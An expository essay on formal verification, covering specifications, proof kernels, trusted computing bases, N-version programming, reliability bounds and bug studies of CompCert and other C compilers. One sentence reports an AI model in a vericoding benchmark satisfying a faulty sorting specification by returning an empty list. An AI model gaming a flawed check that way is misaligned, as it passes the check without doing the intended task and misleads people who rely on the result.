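# Can Fallible Designers Build AI Systems with Guarantees Stronger than Their Own Reliability?

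## What does it mean to prove that software is correct?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise description requires. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Alan Turing in 1949. The early proofs were done on paper and concerned simple programs. Software to help with such proofs followed in the 1970s, and since the mid-2000s researchers have applied it to substantial programs, including a compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) and the core of an operating system.

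Engineers make mistakes, and they also write the proofs. We need to know exactly what a proof establishes before we can say whether it can give an AI system, or any other artifact, a guarantee that its makers' care could not.

### Specification and implementation

Every verification starts with a *specification*, which states precisely, in a formal language, what a program must do, and an *implementation*, which is the program that is supposed to do it. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a first attempt at a specification might be "the output is in order", meaning that no number in the output is larger than any number after it. This specification describes only the result, and the implementation supplies a method for reaching it. Insertion sort, which is how many people arrange a hand of cards, sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number where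 it belongs. Other methods are much faster on long lists, but the same specification applies to all of them.

Programmers usually check whether an implementation works by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) illustrated the limits of this method with a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

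Well-chosen tests help, up to a point. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, their account of a verified operating-system kernel, give this fragment of the programming language C:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches, so they score 100% on a common measure of thoroughness. But they miss two bugs. The program divides by zero in one branch when x = 0 and y = −1, and in the other when x = −1 and y = 0. Any human tester would find these bugs in such a short fragment, but nobody can be sure of having found every bug in a program of thousands of lines.

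### How a proof reaches every input

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that an implementation meets its specification for every input that the assumptions allow. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as all possible lists of numbers, because we can examine how the program works instead of only observing its outputs.

We can prove by induction that insertion sort puts every list in order. An empty list is already in order, and sliding a number into its proper place in an ordered list leaves the list in order. Now suppose that the function works on every list of some length n. Given a list of n + 1 numbers, it sets one aside, sorts the other n (correctly, by assumption) and slides the last one in, so it also works on lists of length n + 1. Since it works for length 0, it works for length 1, therefore for length 2, and so on for every length. The textbook chapter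 *Insertion Sort* breaks the proof into small lemmas along these lines and leaves them to students as exercises.

A proof that software is correct always shows that *if assumptions A hold, then for every input the program P satisfies the specification S.* This conditional form goes back to 1969, when Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation that places a program between two statements. If the first statement is true before the program starts, the second will be true when it finishes. Researchers still use this notation, and *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications written by AI models, begins from the same definition.

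Hoare's own example shows why the wording of the condition matters. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. As long as the remainder is at least y, it subtracts y from the remainder and adds one to the quotient. Hoare proved that, for any nonnegative whole numbers x and y, at the end the quotient times y plus the remainder equals x, and the remainder is smaller than y. If y is zero, the remainder never shrinks and the program runs forever. The theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end, a limit Hoare stated openly. Anyone who also wants the program to finish has to prove that too, as Klein and colleagues did for every call to their kernel.

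### A sorting function that returns nothing

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in order" for every possible input, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. This one-line proof is correct, but the specification leaves out half of what people mean by sorting, which is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

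The fix is to add a second requirement, that the output contain the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each. Without the condition on copies, a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and pass. With both requirements, each list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, and any program that always produces it is a sorting program, whatever its method. Similar mistakes also happen outside textbooks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested AI models on writing programs together with their proofs. One specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, was faulty, and a model satisfied it by returning the empty list.

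So anyone who hears of a "provably correct" sorting function needs to know whether the proof is valid, whether its assumptions are true, and whether S says what people wanted. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of the programming newsletter Computer Things, divides the possible failures in the same way. The distinction matters because a computer can settle only the first question more or less by itself.

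For that, engineers use a *proof assistant*, software in which people write proofs and the computer checks them. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Each has a small core, the *proof kernel*, that checks every step against the rules of a formal logic. If the proof about insertion sort omitted the case in which the new number is larger than everything already in the list, the kernel would reject it, however convincing the author found the argument. The rest of a proof assistant can be large and complicated, with programs that search for proofs or fill in tedious steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that errors in those programs do little harm, because the kernel must still check whatever they produce. A kernel can also be short enough for people to read carefully. Ringer and colleagues describe an attempt to make a checker for proofs about machine code as small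 as possible. The result was under 2,700 lines long.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Lean's standard library contains a verified sorting function, and *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas* has a separate theorem for each half of its specification. The first theorem, that the output has the same items as the input, holds without conditions. The second, that the output is in order, requires the rule for comparing items to be total (of any two items, at least one may stand before the other) and transitive (if a may stand before b, and b before c, then a may stand before c). Sorting rock, paper and scissors by which loses to which violates transitivity. The function will still return all the items, but the theorem about their order no longer applies.

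That assumption is at least visible in the theorem, unlike the assumptions that the compiler translates the program faithfully and that the chip does what its manual describes. The *trusted computing base* is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. For a sorting function running on a laptop, it normally includes the proof kernel, the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

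seL4 is a microkernel, a small version of the part of an operating system that controls the rest. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists among the assumptions that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on ARM processors and roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The developers present the list as a strength because a reader who wants to trust the system can examine a few named pieces instead of many thousands of lines. That is a fair point if the list is complete, but no proof can show that it includes every necessary assumption about the physical world, so people have to check that by other means.

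A proof checker's kernel is even less able to decide whether S says what people wanted. Lean's reference manual warns that the software can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement. Computer Things gives the example of a function named `inc` that should add one to a number but subtracts one. Its only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer, so it is correct in the technical sense. Checking whether a specification is the intended one means comparing a formal text with an intention that exists only in people's heads or in ordinary prose. This is one reason the seL4 developers still test code that they have already verified. Some of their tests check the specification, by confirming that seL4's interface is what they meant it to be.

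### From simple descriptions to detailed programs

Sorting can be specified in two lines, but an operating-system kernel needs a much longer specification. The goal is usually to prove *functional correctness*, which means that the implementation does everything its specification says and nothing that the specification excludes. Programs in C, for example, are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and an attacker may be able to take control. *What the Proof Implies* explains that the functional correctness proof for the seL4 kernel rules out these overflows and several other common kinds of error, provided that the proof's assumptions are true. Nobody has to think of each possible overflow in advance, because the specification excludes them all. As Klein and colleagues acknowledge, this does not make the kernel secure for every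 purpose, because "secure" would first need a formal definition, and the right definition depends on the use.

Engineers usually get from a short description to thousands of lines of C in stages, by *refinement*, which means proving that a detailed program does only what a simpler description allows. In seL4, for example, the scheduler decides which task gets the processor next. The top-level description lets it pick any task that is ready to run, or idle. A second, more detailed description fixes a policy: take the highest priority first, and let tasks of equal priority take turns. Below that is the C code, with its queues and pointers. One proof shows that the top-level description allows everything the second one does, and another shows that the second allows everything the C code does. The C code therefore does only what the top-level description allows, so many properties that engineers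 prove about that description also hold for the code. But the top-level description is so simple that, taken alone, it would also allow a scheduler that idles forever, much as "the output is in order" allowed the empty list.

### Stronger than the makers' own reliability

Dijkstra estimated that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is about pᴺ. For a thousand components, each with a 99% chance of being correct, that chance is below 1 in 20,000. The estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom are, but it gives a rough idea of how unlikely a large program is to be correct when its programmers rely on care alone.

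A guarantee is stronger than its makers' own reliability if the artifact violates its specification far less often than the makers' unaided work would. The artifact does not have to be perfect. This standard is also narrower than what most people mean by reliability. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, say a system can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The standard used here counts only the first kind of failure. The function that always returns an empty list therefore never fails if its specification requires only that its output be in order.

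## How can people who make mistakes build something more reliable than they are?

Engineers have two main ways to make a result more reliable than the people or parts that produce it. They can use redundancy, producing the result several times and taking the majority answer, or they can check each attempt, as formal verification does, and discard the ones that fail. Redundancy works well against random component failures and much less well against design mistakes.

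### Voting

Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which often failed. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that reached print in 1956, showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable parts. His simplest scheme runs three copies of a machine on the same data and feeds their outputs to a component that reports the majority. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Then at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 2.8% when η is 10%. The voting component can also malfunction, with some probability ε, and report the opposite of the majority. The final output is therefore wrong with probability

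ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

or about 3.7% if ε is 1%. In a long calculation, errors build up from stage to stage unless repeated voting keeps removing them. Von Neumann found that voting can do this only if ε is below 1/6. At higher rates the output drifts towards a coin toss.

This scheme's output can never be more reliable than the last component that handles it. Von Neumann removed this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. He considered a machine with 2,500 tubes, each of which errs once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, the machine would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

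Von Neumann thought his procedure impractical with the technology of his day, and he called one of its assumptions, a constant error rate for every component, unrealistic. Software poses a more basic difficulty, because the procedure starts from a design that would be right if every component worked perfectly. If the design is wrong, the larger machine will reliably carry out the wrong design. Similarly, three copies of a faulty program will agree on the same wrong answer.

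In 1978, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a vote among the versions. It was long limited to safety-critical systems because it was expensive, but language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

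Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one carefully debugged specification and did not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

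About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. Students from different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

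The experiment covered one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. Voting can still remove many failures, but engineers cannot calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its versions.

### Searching and checking

Checking works even when people's mistakes are not independent. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Most people will need many guesses, but once somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right. A person who guesses badly but checks every guess this way may take a long time, but will never give a wrong answer as long as the multiplication is correct.

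Proofs about programs have the same asymmetry. Finding one can take ingenuity and many failed attempts, because engineers have to choose the right lemmas and often have to strengthen a statement before they can prove it by induction. Checking a proof is mechanical, and the proof kernel checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is.

If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof and the engineers look for the cause. The proof may have a gap, which they can fill. Or the program may have a bug that makes the statement they are trying to prove false. In that case no valid proof exists, and they will keep failing until they correct the program or change the specification. With either kind of mistake, the engineers have to try again, but the mistake does not reach the users.

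The makers' reliability affects how long the work takes much more than it affects the quality of what they release. Suppose one engineer gets half of their proofs right and another gets one in a hundred right. The second engineer will need about fifty times as many attempts, but the proofs a sound kernel accepts are equally valid whichever engineer wrote them.

But if the kernel has a flaw, the number of attempts matters. Suppose each bad proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted. After a thousand bad proofs, the chance that the kernel had accepted at least one would be about one in a thousand.

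The kernel cannot detect a mistake in the specification, so the method is most useful when the specification is much easier to get right than the program.

### How much a proof can gain

To illustrate how large the gain can be, suppose that engineers make one error in every 1,000 lines of code or specification they write, and that the errors are independent. By Dijkstra's formula pᴺ, the chance that 10,000 lines of code contain no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. The chance that a 100-line specification contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

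The error rate is invented but plausible. Knight and Leveson's programs were each between 327 and 1,004 lines long and together contained 45 known faults after passing their acceptance tests. That is between 1.7 and 5.1 faults per 1,000 lines.

Now suppose that the engineers prove that the 10,000 lines of code meet the 100-line specification. The program can then do something unwanted only if the specification is wrong, an assumption is false or the proof is invalid. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

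P(failure) ≤ P(wrong specification) + P(false assumption) + P(checker accepts a bad proof).

This bound holds whether or not the three are independent, which is an advantage over the calculations for voting. "Failure" here means the program does something unwanted on at least one input, however rare.

If the risk of error is 10% for the specification, 1% for the assumptions and 0.01% for the checker, again only as an illustration, the bound is 11.01%, compared with a chance of more than 99.99% that the unverified code contains an error. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the specification, so halving the risk of a wrong specification would lower the bound to about 6%, while a perfect checker would lower it only to 11%. A second, separately written checker might reduce the checker's share of the risk, though perhaps not by much, since one bad proof has already got past two checkers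 at once. The narrower standard for a guarantee requires only that the program meet its specification, so the risk of a wrong specification no longer counts and the bound falls to about 1%.

The gain depends on the specification being short. With the same error rate, longer specifications soon lose most of their advantage:

| Length of specification | Chance that it has no errors | Compared with 10,000 lines of code |
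|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 90% | about 20,000 times as likely |
| 1,000 lines | 37% | about 8,000 times as likely |
| 5,000 lines | 0.7% | about 150 times as likely |
| 9,000 lines | 0.012% | less than 3 times as likely |

Critics of verification raised this problem as early as 1979, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that algorithms have short specifications but the specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French National Railroad, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill, too many to specify in a page however they are worded.

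Even a very long specification is useful, because a proof that the program meets it will expose any error that is in only one of them. But checking one against the other is close to N-version programming with two versions. If the engineers misunderstood the task, they may have put the same mistake into both. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the comparison is useful only if the two were written independently. In practice they are not, because engineers change the program after rereading the specification and the specification after watching the program fail.

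### Why testing is not enough

The simpler method of running the finished program for a long time and counting its failures works well for measuring ordinary reliability, but the most critical systems need failure rates far too low to measure this way. Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures to be so rare that they expect none in the life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derive the usual target from this requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, spends about ten million hours in the air. If there are 100 different ways for a catastrophe to begin, each can happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

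A program that fails once in a billion hours will run on one machine for an average of about 114,000 years before failing. Ten machines would still need more than 11,000 years, and a single failure would be very weak evidence for an exact rate. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from calculations of this kind, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

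Extrapolating from the bugs already removed does not help much. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on an input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program failed only once in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

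Faster computers weaken this argument for some programs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need little more than a year of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Rushby explain that even fast tests support a reliability figure only if the test inputs are as common as they will be in real operation and the testers can tell whether each answer is right. They estimate that the lowest failure rate testing can show in practice is about one in 10,000 demands, or occasions when the system has to act.

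Testing also cannot show that separately written versions fail independently when failures are this rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

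A proof avoids the problem because it does not sample inputs. But by the same calculation, no experiment could confirm that verified programs fail less than once in a billion hours, which limits what anyone can claim for proofs. Butler and Finelli accepted this and wrote that, for systems this critical, the choice between voting and formal verification must be based on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

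### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine what testing can establish with what a proof can. They considered emergency systems with two channels, each of which can do the job alone. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, either channel can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of errors, so the requirement was that the channel fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never have a critical failure however long it operates. If the simple channel were software, a formal specification and a proof would be good evidence of perfection.

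Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Imperfection is a fact about the whole of channel B and not about today's demand. If we already know p_B, seeing A fail today gives us no reason to change it. We can therefore multiply:

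P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because a demand that one channel fails on is more likely than average to be difficult, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it too.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. Safety assessors have to estimate them, and some doubts affect both estimates at once, above all the doubt whether the engineers understood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby collect these shared doubts in a separate term, C. Writing P_A and P_B for the assessors' estimates, they get

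P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B.

They suggest values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which give a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. That is fifty times better than channel A alone, and it requires only 99% confidence that B is perfect. If engineers reduced both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. A mistaken requirement limits this system much as a wrong specification limits a verified program.

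An incident in 2005 shows what such a shared fault can look like. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines for lack of fuel, although its other tanks held plenty. One of its two fuel computers was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure, the kind of event that C has to cover.

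Littlewood and Rushby's inequality is sound, but its inputs are judgements. They admit that nobody has experience assessing the probability that a program is imperfect, and they chose a cautious value of 10⁻². They also distinguish a perfect program from one with a valid proof, because the specification in the proof may be flawed.

### Can anyone trust a proof that nobody reads?

De Millo and colleagues doubted that a long formal proof could give anyone confidence in a program, even if every step was correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it in their own words, generalised it and used it in other work, not because a chain of formal steps leads to it. This process corrects many errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. American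 and Japanese topologists once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but could find no error in either. The American result gained favour only after another group produced a third proof that supported it.

De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs will never get this kind of attention because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so trusting it would take blind faith. They added that the message would never appear for a real system anyway, because any sufficiently large and complex human artifact is imperfect. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), funding for program verification fell after the paper appeared, and students were told to avoid the field.

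Machine checking addresses much of this. Nobody has to read 20,000 lines of proof if a kernel has checked every line. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and somebody has to examine the kernel, but all of these can be far shorter than the proof. The social process also continues, because many people use the same kernel for unrelated proofs and so have many chances to find a flaw in it.

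De Millo and colleagues also relied on evidence that computers could not find such proofs without human help. That matters less than they thought, because a proof assistant needs to automate only the checking, and people can do as much of the searching as necessary. Their prediction about real systems was wrong, since engineers have now verified a compiler and an operating-system kernel. A critic who answered them in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal later credited the paper with excellent observations, but objected that it offered a false choice between engineering without any verification and a version of verification that only naive enthusiasts believed in.

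Several of those observations still stand. De Millo and colleagues noted that the step from an informal idea of a program to a formal specification must itself be informal, so no kernel can check it. The main safeguard for the specification is still colleagues reading it and arguing about it, which is harder than in mathematics. Computational Complexity notes that the intended meaning of a mathematical statement is usually clear, whereas it is difficult even to state carefully what one wants to prove about a program.

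Real systems also change all the time. A proof covers one version of a program and one specification, so if either changes, somebody may have to repair the proof. The philosopher James Fetzer later raised a separate objection, that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave.

De Millo and colleagues also warned that people who are sure a system cannot fail remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage, which they called the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs should not have any. In the illustrative sum above, the risk that remains after a proof is about 11%, most of it from the specification. A safeguard can reduce that part of the risk only if it does not rely on the same specification.

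## Do verified compilers contain fewer bugs than ordinary ones?

Compilers are a good test of whether proof makes software more reliable. Verified and ordinary compilers exist for the same language, so anyone can give them the same programs and compare the results.

Compilers translate source code into machine instructions. Most also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if it gives the same result every time.

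Compilers sometimes produce a wrong translation without warning, which is called a *miscompilation*. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from GCC, a widely used C compiler. The version that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into machine code that returned "true".

Compiler bugs hardly matter for everyday software, because its source code contains far more bugs than the compiler adds. They matter much more for flight controls. If engineers prove that their source code is correct and the compiler then mistranslates it, the proof no longer applies to the program that runs. Some makers of critical software therefore turn off all optimisation and read through the machine code by hand. The review takes time, and the unoptimised program runs more slowly.

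### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute INRIA and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. They released it to the public in 2008. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as everything the outside world can observe: its inputs and outputs, whether it ends, and whether it ends in an error. Running time and memory use do not count. Suppose that the compiler turns a source program S into compiled code C without reporting an error. Then

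S is safe ⟹ for every behaviour B, if C can behave as B, then S can behave as B.

The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. The compiled program may therefore have fewer possible behaviours than the source, so the guarantee is only that it has no new ones.

"Safe" means that the source program never performs an operation such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. The C standard calls such operations *undefined behaviour* and places no requirements on how a compiler treats a program that performs one. Ordinary compilers take advantage of this. Yang and colleagues mention that GCC, Intel's compiler and LLVM (the other leading open-source compiler) treated x + 1 > x as true for every integer x, although the same compilers computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. CompCert's theorem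 does not cover unsafe programs.

The theorem also doesn't cover programs that CompCert rejects. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, just as a function that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification of sorting that requires only that the output be in order. Leroy accepts this and relies on testing to show that the compiler handles useful programs.

With a verified compiler, any property engineers prove about a safe program's behaviour from its source code also holds for the compiled code, so they do not have to prove it again.

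### Fifteen passes

CompCert's manual describes 15 passes, each of which either optimises the program or translates it into a form closer to machine code. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole sequence preserves it too. The proofs are usually longer than the code. For example, the inlining pass, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body, takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof (Monniaux and Six, 2021, *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*).

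About 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, including every optimisation. The unproved ones run at the start and end of compilation. At the start, they expand abbreviations in the source text and work out details such as the types of expressions, a step called *elaboration*. At the end, they print the result as assembly language, a readable form of machine code, which separate programs turn into an executable file. Some of these steps have no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about them.

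### Checking the output of an unproved pass

Engineers can leave a compiler pass unproved and check its work with a *validator*, a program that compares the pass's input with its output and accepts only if it can establish that they behave the same way. If the validator rejects the output, the compiler reports an error or keeps the earlier version of the program. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. This is again the method of searching and checking, except that the check runs at every compilation.

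Register allocation is a typical use of validation. A program may use hundreds of variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers to hold them, and finding a good assignment of variables to registers takes elaborate algorithms. *Validating register allocation and spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) describes a validator for such assignments and proves it sound in Rocq. CompCert has used a validated register allocator since 2013.

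Monniaux and Six used the same method to copy the first round of a loop and place it in front of the loop, which makes further optimisations possible. Their unproved code returns the new program and a map f, which gives, for every place p′ in the new program, the place f(p′) in the old program that it came from. The proved checker then confirms that

- the instruction at p′ is the same as the instruction at f(p′), and
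- whenever the new program can go from p′ to s′, the old program goes from f(p′) to f(s′) in the same case.

If both hold everywhere, the two programs execute the same instructions in the same order. A bug in the unproved code can make the compiled program slower but not incorrect.

An optimisation can be useful even when it is based on faulty reasoning. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote, along with its proofs, under Rinard's supervision. One early optimisation was based on the assumption that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop sets the variable to several different constants. The checker rejected the optimisation in such loops and allowed it in the others, where it was correct. The checker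 is about 1,000 lines long and its proof is more than 4,500, but they meant that Rinard never had to read the 1,350 lines of optimisation code.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

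This works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. If a random program depends on any of these, two compilers can produce different outputs without either being wrong. Csmith therefore builds each program piece by piece and discards any piece that would make it unsafe. It puts arithmetic inside small functions that guard against overflow, forces array positions into range and tracks where every pointer might point. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. About a tenth of the programs seemed to run forever, so the testers set a time limit.

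*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers used Csmith to find fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs. Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith itself, by showing that some of the programs it generated contained undefined behaviour.

The comparison relies on a vote among compilers, which can give the wrong answer if several share a mistake. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often do. Yang and colleagues looked for such shared mistakes and never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They think this is because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on a compiler's internal form of the program, and these forms differ greatly between compilers. But the test would have missed any mistake that all the compilers shared.

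Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers: GCC, LLVM, three other open-source compilers, five commercial products and CompCert. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed.

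The most common cause was an optimisation that did not properly check whether it was safe to apply. For example, "x = 3 or x < 5" means the same as "x < 5", because 3 is less than 5. One version of LLVM applied this rule to "x = 0 or x < −3". It compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, so the bits for −3 were read as a very large positive number. Since 0 was smaller than that number, LLVM wrongly dropped the case x = 0.

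The bugs were distributed as follows:

| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end (most optimisation) | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end (produces instructions) | 17 | 74 | 2 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | a handful of crashes |

All six front-end bugs in CompCert were in unproved code. One made CompCert 1.6 treat −1 as greater than 1, again by confusing signed and unsigned numbers. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

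The two back-end bugs had a different cause. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits that the PowerPC processor allows for it. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof was valid but its specification was wrong. The assembler, the separate program that produces the final machine code, rejected the instruction, so no user would have received a faulty program.

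By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one of the 11 compilers in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation, despite about six years of processor time spent trying. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the middle end, where CompCert had none. Csmith was much less suited to testing the front end, where it found six bugs.

### Where later bugs turned up

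Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that has to be right for CompCert's guarantee to hold. They covered the official version and two research versions, and reviewed the bugs people had found over the years, none of which was in the verified parts.

Two of the bugs were in elaboration. In one, a line of C declared a new four-element array t and then a second array of the same size as t. CompCert gave the second array the size of an older array, also named t, which had three elements.

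Most of the bugs were at the end of the compiler, in the code that expands and prints instructions. CompCert printed the arguments of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. A research version printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result, until tests with random programs exposed the mistake. A faulty check in the code for copying blocks of memory caused silent miscompilations on four kinds of processor. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and they survived because the instructions are rare and nobody had tested every case.

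Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors in the formal descriptions of instructions. Several descriptions omitted the fact that an instruction overwrites a certain register. This seems to have done no harm, because CompCert never kept anything it needed in those registers. But somebody could have added an optimisation that kept needed values there, proved it correct, and ended up with a verified compiler that produced wrong code.

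Users could also easily overlook that the theorem at first applied only to programs compiled in one piece. Most large C programs consist of many files that are compiled separately and then joined. CompCert 2.4 could miscompile a two-file program so that it printed 2 instead of 0, because one of the compiler's analyses was correct only for whole programs. Version 2.7 extended the proof to separate compilation.

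Researchers have worked hard to reduce the number of other things that CompCert's users must trust, such as the tool that translates the compiler from Rocq into runnable OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no miscompilation that this tool had caused. They instead recommend that developers test the printing of every instruction, move the choice between special cases into proved code, and above all compare the formal descriptions of processors and operating systems with the real ones. A detailed formal model of ARM processors already exists, and its developers have run it against ARM's own test suite, but CompCert's description is too abstract to connect to it directly.

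### Proving more of the chain

Extending the proof also shrinks the trusted part. CakeML is a verified compiler for a functional programming language, and its proof extends to machine code, so its users do not need to trust a separate assembler.

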